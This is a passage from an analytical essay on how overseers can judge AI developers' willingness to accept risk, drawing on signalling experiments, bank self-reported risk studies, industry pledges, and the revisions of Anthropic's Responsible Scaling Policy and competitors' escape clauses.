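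In the earlier example with three firms, the 10% firm had a burden of $0.2bn because the overseer assumed the worst about silent firms. If the overseer had assumed they were average, that burden would have fallen almost by half, to $0.107bn. The 5% firm would then gain less than $0.007bn by disclosing its proof, so even a small cost of disclosure would keep it silent too. Disclosure therefore requires either an overseer that treats silence as a bad sign or a rule that makes disclosure compulsory.

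In a more recent experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

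Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons. A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw enough information to identify the good system with certainty.

| Lemons out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Gain from labels, in coins per ten decisions |
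|---|---|---|
| Three | 87.5% | 36.4 |
| Six | 67% | 23.8 |
| Nine | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer was worth 30 coins, so with three lemons the labels led to about one more correct answer in every ten. People did not hand over more decisions when they had labels, but they chose better systems for the decisions they handed over. Full information raised earnings by 91.4 coins with nine lemons. Even then, people handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system answered correctly nine times in ten.

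This supports the disclosure view, up to a point. A checked but incomplete fact improved decisions as long as most of the systems that passed the check were good. If most bold developers could also pass an outside review, for example because all their current models happened to be safe, the review would be about as useful as the label in the third row. The simulated sellers also did not choose what buyers saw, so Erlei and colleagues' results show how people read disclosures, not whether firms would make them.

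### Banks that name their own limit

In the 1990s, US bank regulators considered a scheme in which a bank would state, at the start of a period, the most it expected to lose on trading. The bank would have to hold that much capital and pay a penalty if it lost more. The Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on the idea in 1995, and two of its economists discussed it in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997).

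Suppose that holding an extra dollar of capital for a quarter costs a bank 1 cent, and that the penalty is 50 cents for each dollar of loss beyond the limit. Raising the limit by a dollar costs the bank 1 cent for certain and saves it 50 cents if losses go past the limit. The bank therefore keeps raising the limit until the chance of exceeding it is 1/50, or 2%. In general, it stops where the probability of a larger loss equals the cost of capital divided by the penalty rate. One bank might choose $80m and another $300m, and the regulator could learn from each choice what loss the bank expects to exceed only 2% of the time, without modeling its trades.

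Kupiec and O'Brien thought precommitment would improve on both existing approaches. Standard formulas measured risk inaccurately, which distorted banks' investments and encouraged them to look for loopholes. Banks could instead calculate risk with their own models, but regulators had a significant chance of missing a bad model. A precommitment could also reflect managers' judgement and their confidence that they could cut losses in time.

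The limit shows how risky a bank thinks its trading is, but not, separately, how much risk the bank is willing to take. Two banks with the same trades and costs would name the same limit even if they felt differently about the danger of failing. If one cared less about the penalty, it would name a lower limit and look safer.

A regulator also cannot collect the penalty from an insolvent bank, a limitation that Kupiec and O'Brien included in their model. Suppose the bank in the example has a 1% chance of a loss large enough to ruin it. The bank has no reason to worry about a penalty in that case, so it raises the limit only until there is a 2% chance of a loss that exceeds the limit but leaves the bank solvent. The total chance of exceeding the limit is then 3%. The scheme therefore works worst for the largest losses. Critics added that a fine would weaken a bank just after it had lost a lot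 of money, when regulators least wanted that to happen.

The New York Clearing House, an association of big banks, organised a trial. Eight large banks, including Chase Manhattan and Citibank, took part at first, according to American Banker's *Big banks test setting own market risk capital levels*. The number later rose to ten. American Banker's *In Focus* reported that none of the ten exceeded its limit in the first quarter. Jill Considine, the Clearing House's president, said the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or their main regulator to see them go over.

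That is some evidence that the risk of embarrassment can make firms more careful about what they state, even before anyone has agreed on a fine. But the lack of breaches is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of the ten banks had set a limit with a 1% chance of being breached in a quarter, and their losses were independent, the chance of no breaches that quarter would have been 90%. If they had been much less careful and accepted a 5% chance, it would still have been 60%.

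*Pilot exercise* (Considine, 1998) reported that the participants considered precommitment a viable alternative to the rule based on banks' own models. But the most important question they left open was what would happen to a bank that broke its limit. Considine was also writing for the banks, which had an interest in setting their own requirements. Regulators never adopted the scheme, so nobody found out how banks would behave if they faced a real penalty.

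### Banks that grade their own risk

Regulators instead let banks use their own models. Under the market-risk rule, as the Chicago Fed described it in 1996, a bank estimated a ten-day loss that it was 99% confident it would not exceed. Regulators multiplied this figure by at least three to set the bank's capital requirement, and could raise the multiplier if the model performed badly. A lower estimate therefore saved the bank money immediately, and any penalty came later.

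Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, compared large banks' own risk estimates with their later trading results. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses in the following quarter exceeded its self-reported risk level substantially more often. The under-reporting was worse at banks with large trading operations and during stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate estimates.

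A bank's losses could also exceed its estimates through bad luck, or because weaker banks have worse models. To separate these causes from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rule. Regulators raised the multiplier only after a bank's losses had exceeded its estimates more than a certain number of times, so the benefit of under-reporting changed abruptly at that point. The banks' behaviour changed there too, which makes bad luck or worse models a less likely explanation.

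*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates for large loans that they fund together. Each bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default, and because the borrower is the same, differences in the loans cannot explain why the estimates differ. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, and across whole portfolios the gap was as large as one percentage point. Their estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they seemed to be less informative as well as too low.

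*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines German banks' switch to using their own models to set capital requirements for loans. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the older, flatter rule. For loans under the new system, actual default rates were about 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans still under the old rule, where the predictions did not affect capital requirements, showed no similar bias.

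The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. This suggests that they knew about the danger and were dishonest rather than optimistic, which the report alone could not show. An AI overseer could look for similar contradictions. For instance, if a developer reported a very low risk that its model would escape control but paid for expensive internal precautions against an escape, its spending might be the better guide to its beliefs. The overseer would have to avoid punishing this spending, or developers would cut back on precautions.

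Of the four views, these studies count most against any form of disclosure in which a firm grades itself and gains from a good grade. They give some support to the view that an overseer should set one rule without relying on what the firm reports. In Germany, the cruder rule gave banks no reason to skew their estimates. But Kupiec and O'Brien's objection to standard formulas still applies, because a flat rule can push a bank towards the riskiest loans in each category, which earn more and need no extra capital.

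### Pledges, confessions and pay

After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow environmental and safety codes, but for the first decade nobody outside the industry checked whether they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

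*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies reported to the US government. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

Supporters of costly signals would expect something like this, because an unenforced pledge requires nothing of a firm and the riskiest firms may have the most to gain from looking safe. Responsible Care was an imperfect test because the trade association required its members to take part, and firms joined the association for other reasons as well. But it shows that an industry can maintain a safety pledge for years even if the pledge doesn't help outsiders identify its safer members.

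Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that had not. Regulators went on to inspect the self-reporters less. Those facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved.

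Unlike a pledge, a confession gives the regulator a specific fact to check and exposes the company to some harm. The threat of inspection encouraged companies to confess. Short and Toffel's earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

This is the most encouraging field evidence for the combination of audits and self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell proposed. Its main weakness as evidence about AI is that many of the reported violations were minor, such as missing paperwork. A company that reports a late form is probably well organised, but it might still conceal something that could shut it down. AI developers' reports of safety incidents to state regulators could similarly indicate how carefully they monitor their models, but would reveal less about what a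 developer would do with a model it believed to be dangerous and very profitable.

One study comes closer to measuring an attitude. An executive's pension and deferred salary resemble a loan to the company, because they may be lost if it fails. An executive who is owed a lot of this money should therefore take fewer risks. Suppose an executive owns $30m of shares and can approve a project that would raise the share price by 20% but has a 10% chance of bankrupting the company. On average, the shares would be worth 0.9 × $36m, or $32.4m, so the executive approves the project. With a $30m pension also at stake, the average is 0.9 × $66m, or $59.4m, less than the $60m the executive already has.

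In early 2007, US companies had to disclose these pensions and deferred payments in detail for the first time. Wei and Yermack (2011), in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, found that when a chief executive turned out to have large holdings of this kind, the company's bonds rose in price, its shares fell, and both became less volatile. Bondholders mostly want a company to survive, while shareholders gain more from successful gambles, so investors had apparently concluded that the company would take less risk than they had thought.

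This supports verifiable disclosure, and it suggests that overseers should ask for facts that shape a developer's attitude to risk, such as pay contracts, which an auditor can read, instead of asking about the attitude itself. However, the prices show only what investors believed, and a developer's leaders may care about things besides money. An executive with a large pension might still release a dangerous model, believing that a rival would do worse.

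### From students and banks to a few developers

Both laboratory and field evidence show that imperfect separation is normal. In the laboratory, most able workers bought education but many did not, and in the field, banks' estimates were too low but still had some value. An overseer should therefore expect something like partial pooling and decide how far to move its confidence. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that the problem often lies with the reader of a signal. Students believed inflated messages, and professional supervisors for years let banks' own estimates determine the banks' capital.

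In Cai and Wang's experiment, students told the truth more than their interests required, whereas banks biased their estimates downward when they had most to gain. The size of the stakes probably explains part of this difference, since the students' average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32, depending on the session. Banks also employ specialists who work on these estimates full time and know what a lower figure is worth. Where the two conflict, the banks are the better guide to how a large AI developer would behave.

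The banks in the precommitment trial set cautious limits, which seems to contradict this. But they hoped the trial would persuade regulators, and American Banker's report covers a single quarter. The under-reporting that Begley and colleagues found was concentrated in banks whose capital had fallen. A good record when a firm is doing well may therefore be weak evidence of how it will report under pressure.

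None of these experiments or industries dealt with events as rare as the ones that worry AI overseers. In the experiment by Kübler and colleagues, employers learned each worker's true ability after every round, and a bank sees its trading results every day. A bank might say that its losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of days. If that is true, there is about an 11% chance that they will exceed it on more than four days in a 250-day year. If the real figure is 3%, the chance is about 87%, so a regulator that counts those days will usually notice.

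Banks under-reported despite this check, and a developer would face almost no comparable check. If it released four models a year and estimated each one's risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.5% when it was really 5%, it would have an 81% chance of getting through the year without one.

A signal that is right 86% of the time is very useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because the mistakes average out. An overseer of five developers may make only one mistake, but it could be about the firm that matters most. With so few firms, however, the overseer can study each one in far more depth than any employer in these experiments could study a person, and its own staff can read the evidence behind a report.

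Overseers could avoid part of the problem by adapting precommitment to frequent events. A developer might state the largest number of serious safeguard failures it expects in a quarter and pay a fine for each failure above that number. Outsiders would need to find the failures themselves, because otherwise the developer would stop looking for them. The fines would also be small enough for the developer to pay, whereas a fine after a catastrophe might not be.

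Plosser and Santos's method may transfer even better, because it doesn't require any failures. An overseer could ask every developer to estimate the risk from the same model, such as one with downloadable weights, and see who consistently gives the lowest figures. Developers would have less reason to understate the risk from another developer's model, so the overseer should also compare these estimates with the ones they give for similar models of their own. A developer that was much more lenient towards its own models would look like the German banks. The comparison would expose biased estimates, but the overseer would still need to see a release decision to learn how much risk the developer will accept.

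## Do developers' stated limits hold under competition?

AI developers publish their limits in their safety frameworks, mostly in words rather than numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already use.

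All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. A company that combined the best existing practices would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance. Developers can copy the role of chief risk officer from banks, but nobody has an established method for calculating the chance that a model causes a catastrophe.

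xAI had looked like an exception. In a July 2025 table by SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, it scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, while Meta scored 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. By December, xAI was below 25%, like all the others. It may have changed its framework or the graders may have become stricter, so the two scores don't reliably show whether xAI's attitude changed.

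xAI also did badly when graders looked beyond its framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked nine developers on their safety efforts, and The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that xAI fell three places to seventh. Anthropic came first with a C+. These results are compatible, because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was on paper, and a company can write down a precise limit while doing little else for safety.

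In the running example, both firms could publish a 1% risk limit and get full marks. If the bold firm then broke that limit by releasing a model with a 5% risk, California's maximum fine of $1m would be only 0.2% of the $0.5bn the firm expects to gain from the release.

A stated limit is more useful to an overseer that compares versions over time, because a firm that wants to loosen a precise limit has to do it in public. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear justification. Anthropic's changes are the best documented.

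### The rise and fall of a pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. This was similar to the promise in the running example, except that the threshold was a capability level instead of a probability.

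| Version | If safeguards were not ready | How competitors' behaviour mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause | It might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic would pause | It might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent ones |
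| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Anthropic would adopt its strictest safeguards only if competitors did or if it had a clear lead |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No general pledge, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | As in version 3.0 |

The escape clause became much broader in the 2024 version, which required only a careless competitor rather than something close to a world emergency, as in 2023. Anthropic did say that if it used the clause, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

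In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It promised to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did. But it turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. It also began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

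Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

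Neither promise applies when Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough. With four close competitors, each 70% likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 24%. A bold firm that signed the same policy would expect the policy to cost 0.24 × $0.25bn, or $0.06bn per model, much less than the $0.2bn it would save through light oversight. So an overseer learns little about a firm's risk tolerance from its willingness to adopt such a policy.

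### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer cannot control the total risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would then lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe.

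The argument for staying in the race can be right. Suppose a competitor will release a model whatever Anthropic does, and the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses. Anthropic's release would add 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, but by staying at the frontier Anthropic could develop safety methods that the competitor copies, cutting the competitor's risk by 1 point. The total would then be 4.5%, compared with 5% if Anthropic paused. If the copied methods cut the competitor's risk by only 0.2 points, the total would be 5.3%, and Anthropic should pause.

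This argument depends on how much influence the company has over others, which is hard to measure and which the company has an obvious reason to overestimate. A risk-tolerant company that cared only about revenue would also find the argument convenient, so overseers can't infer a company's risk tolerance from its use of the argument.

Amodei's evidence for this influence comes mainly from hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. Cheap or popular practices could plausibly spread this way, but it is harder to get a competitor to copy a pause that costs months of revenue.

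Competition also makes a developer's releases harder to interpret. Callander and Li, who study the regulation of innovative industries, argue that competition can reduce how much regulators learn from firms. In the running example without competition, a release at 5% proved that a firm was bold. If competition pushes the cautious firm to release half of its 5% models, an overseer that starts at even odds and sees such a release should still see a one-in-three chance that the firm is cautious.

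### The cost of admitting that a model is dangerous

Anthropic's other reason concerns honesty. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Suppose the cautious firm's model has crossed a threshold, but the firm has good safeguards and estimates the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. Releasing the model is worth $0.5bn to the firm. A competitor with weaker safeguards is about to release a similar model with a 5% risk. The cautious firm cares about harm to others and counts a catastrophe caused by a competitor as a $60bn loss, so it expects to lose $3bn from the competitor's release. Announcing that it had crossed the threshold would have a 10% chance of making the competitor hold back, so the announcement is worth $0.3bn.

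The firm announces the danger if it has made no pause pledge, but keeps quiet if a pledge would then force it to give up its own $0.5bn release. Neither the competitor nor the overseer then hears the warning. A pledge triggered by a firm's own announcements can therefore lead even a cautious firm to hide danger.

But if a developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold and nothing follows, an overseer learns only about the model. Anthropic's pledge to pause could have revealed something about its willingness to give up money if it had ever declared a threshold crossed and then paused. One solution, as with the commitments tied to an outside measurement, is to let an independent evaluator decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The firm could then keep its pledge without a reason to ignore signs of a crossing.

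Events since February fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In an early November version, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A company that had to pause on meeting the threshold would probably have waited for firmer evidence before saying it had done so.

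Anthropic may instead have disclosed the decision because a company selling shares can face legal trouble for hiding an important risk from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and a paragraph in a securities filing would be an odd place for it if Anthropic mainly wanted to warn the world.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. Until February, it had one threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It had promised that if a model reached the lower threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that promise and replaced both thresholds with a single test, whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024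 AI progress into one year. Anthropic revised the test in April and again in July.

The July revision addresses a case in which AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. For example, progress would have halved without AI, but AI doubles it back to its old pace. Anthropic reasons that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue at the same speed rather than accelerate. That distinction is sensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. But because the limit has been revised, anyone checking whether Anthropic kept to it has to specify which month's version they are using.

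### Other developers' escape clauses

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their limits depend on their competitors. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

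OpenAI's clause is the more informative of the two because it requires the company to announce an adjustment, which outsiders can then question. But the requirement to stay more protective than a competitor is a weak limit. If a reckless developer released a model with a 10% risk, a company that had promised to stay below 1% could go up to 9% and still comply. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure risk relative to each other, their standards could weaken together.

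An escape clause makes a promise a weaker signal even if the firm never abuses it. Suppose a firm promises not to release a model above 2% unless a competitor already has one on the market. If the clause applies with probability e, the promise costs the bold firm (1 − e) × $0.25bn, so it deters the bold firm from signing only if e is at most 0.2.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose each competitor has an even chance of being bold, and a bold one releases a 5% model half the time. With only one competitor, e is 25%, and the promise costs the bold firm $0.19bn, slightly less than the $0.2bn reward. With four competitors, there is a 68% chance that at least one releases a 5% model, and the cost falls to about $0.08bn. A promise with this exception can therefore separate the firms only when competitors are unusually trustworthy or a regulator holds them to the same limit.

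In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a race in which companies can develop AI safely or cut corners to go faster. Punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, because the faster route is sometimes better for society. Letting companies choose whether to sign a binding agreement, and punishing only those that sign and then break it, led to good outcomes across the kinds of short race they studied. Either other companies or an institution could impose the punishment, but some punishment was necessary.

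Nobody had the power to punish Anthropic in this way for dropping its pledge. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company. Yet Anthropic raised $81.3bn by selling shares that November, so the loss of trust did not deter investors, some of whom may have been relieved that the company was less likely to pause. Different audiences value a reputation for caution differently, and a developer that loses it among safety researchers may still be able to raise money.

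### The critics' case and Anthropic's answer

Williams and Freund disliked the February change at first. They worried that without the pledge Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

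They became more positive after studying the details. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it would not honour. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They were also pleased that the new Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

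The weak point in this defence is that Anthropic assesses most of its own work. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. It had set a date and a measurable comparison, which is more than most developers offer, but it also chose the goal and judged the result. Meeting a goal early is evidence of competence and effort, but it is little evidence of what the company would give up if a goal were expensive to meet.

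Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have kept more promises that did not depend on its competitors. For instance, it could have set a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither step would have reduced its lead much, so competition does not explain why Anthropic took neither.

Other critics were much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its safety image to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

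According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some have worked for or founded other AI companies, so they may have interests of their own, but such a varied group is unlikely to share the same interests.

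The charge about the pledge is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic published with an explanation, and fits the November filing better. The charge about racing is also partly documented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. But a company could adopt that plan because it is optimistic about the risks or because it is willing to take large ones, so the plan doesn't reveal Anthropic's risk tolerance.

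Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked about the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Twelve days after the statement, Amodei published a general defence of the company's strategy. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a limit of a kind, but outsiders cannot check it because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have not said what evidence would change their minds.

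### A delay that no pledge required

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, which is better evidence than the essay's arguments. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

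Anthropic was now pausing, nine months after it had dropped its promise to do so. A reader who relied on its written policy at the time would have underestimated its willingness to pause, just as a reader of the 2023 policy might have overestimated it.

It is less clear how much the delay cost. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a model earns well for about six months, six weeks is 23% of that time. In the earlier example of delays, the bold firm refused to wait if waiting meant losing at least 21% of a model's value, so losing the full six weeks would be just enough to deter it. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out. If it made up for two weeks, the loss would be only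 15%, which a bold firm would accept for the same reward.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see when it begins. But it also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more believable because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and its timing makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay in response to the November statement.

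According to the post, Anthropic also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the products that currently bring in revenue arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although an index change that forced some funds to buy may explain part of the rise. If investors do reward a delay, a risk-tolerant firm would also have reason to announce one.

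OpenAI had slowed down as well. A spokesperson said in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). When competitors pause at the same time, each of them loses less ground. This is good for safety, but it makes each pause weaker evidence of a developer's caution, because even a bold firm can wait if nobody is overtaking it. A delay reveals the most when competitors are speeding ahead, and Anthropic says it cannot promise that kind of delay.

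### What the dropped pledge reveals

Anthropic may have dropped its pledge because it was willing to accept more risk than it had claimed, because competition had changed its calculation, or because the pledge had never restrained it.

Dropping a pledge under competition is weak evidence that a firm is bold. Suppose nine in ten bold firms would drop theirs, and so would six in ten cautious ones. An overseer who first thought a firm equally likely to be bold or cautious should be 40% confident that it is cautious if it drops its pledge, and 80% confident if it keeps it. If competition were so fierce that eight in ten cautious firms dropped their pledges, dropping one would lower the overseer's confidence only to 47%. By dropping its pledge, Anthropic therefore mostly lost a chance to show that it is cautious.

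The timing weakens the explanation from competition. In February, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and staying in the race. A company that expected never to need a pause would have had little reason to remove the pledge, so the removal suggests that Anthropic thought the old policy might soon require it to pause. That is compatible with caution, but a bold firm would also do this if it saw its first 5% model approaching.

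The pledge arguably never bound Anthropic. It had an exception from the start, which Anthropic could widen and did widen after a year. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

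California might have enforced the promise, since it requires developers to follow their published frameworks. But Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, including his complaint that this document has no binding provisions on the internal use of models.

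A bold firm can profit from a promise that it can withdraw at will. In the running example, it would make the promise, gain $0.2bn from light oversight on each model, and withdraw the promise when a model turned out to carry a 5% risk. Half of all models carry that risk, so the firm would benefit from light oversight on two models on average, gaining $0.4bn without ever holding back a model.

A notice period would fix much of this. If a withdrawal applied only to models the firm had not yet begun to test, the bold firm would have to shelve its first 5% model, and the promise would again cost it $0.25bn on average. Anthropic could still change its policy as it learned more, which is its stated reason for treating the policy as a living document, but it could not change the policy for a model whose risk it already knew.

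An overseer can also look at which rules a developer supports for the whole industry. A cautious firm that gave up its pledge because of competition should want a rule that binds its competitors too, since that would remove its reason for giving up the pledge. Williams and Freund made this point in March, judging that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. The draft bill that leaked in October supported their criticism. Amodei's November proposals are considerably stronger. As Mathur describes them, they would let regulators block a model's training and internal use, as well as its sale, if the regulators found the risk unacceptable.

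Even a bold firm risks little by asking for such a law while the law is unlikely to pass, so the proposals alone do not show that a firm is cautious. The January training run may be better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. If the company wrote down now what "good enough" means and showed it to the evaluators who already work inside its offices, they could later report whether it had waited to meet that standard or lowered it to start on time.

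## Can a developer lose enough for penalties to reveal anything?

Anthropic might lose very little even if evaluators reported that it had lowered its security standard. Fines, bonds and lawsuits can make breaking a promise expensive only if the developer has enough to lose, and it may not have enough after a catastrophe.

### Losses that a firm cannot suffer

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 judgment the same as one with a $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they have.

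Suppose a developer owns $10bn, cares only about its own money and could cause $100bn of harm. It would lose $10bn in a catastrophe, so it releases any model with a risk below 10%, as the bold firm does. If its owners had to pay the full $100bn, they might stop at 1%. But they can't lose more than $10bn, so how they feel about larger losses doesn't affect the decision. A company whose assets fell from $100bn to $10bn would raise its tolerance from 1% to 10% even if its attitude to risk stayed the same. An overseer should therefore check a firm's balance sheet before treating its releases as evidence of that attitude.

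Fear of the losses a firm can suffer still matters. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some risk-averse people who could not pay in full for harm they caused spend more on care than some who could. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company might be very careful with it, but would be protecting the $10bn and not the other $90bn.

Limited assets also reduce spending on safety. Suppose $0.3bn of work would cut a model's risk from 5% to 4%, preventing $1bn of expected harm. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, this would save the developer with $10bn only $0.1bn, so the developer would skip the work. Shavell finds that a negligence rule does better, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts counted this work as proper care, it would remove the developer's whole expected liability of $0.5bn, so the developer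 would pay for it. The developer would then release the model, with its remaining 4% risk, and owe nothing if it caused harm. Rich and poor firms would also take the same care, so an overseer would learn less from watching them.

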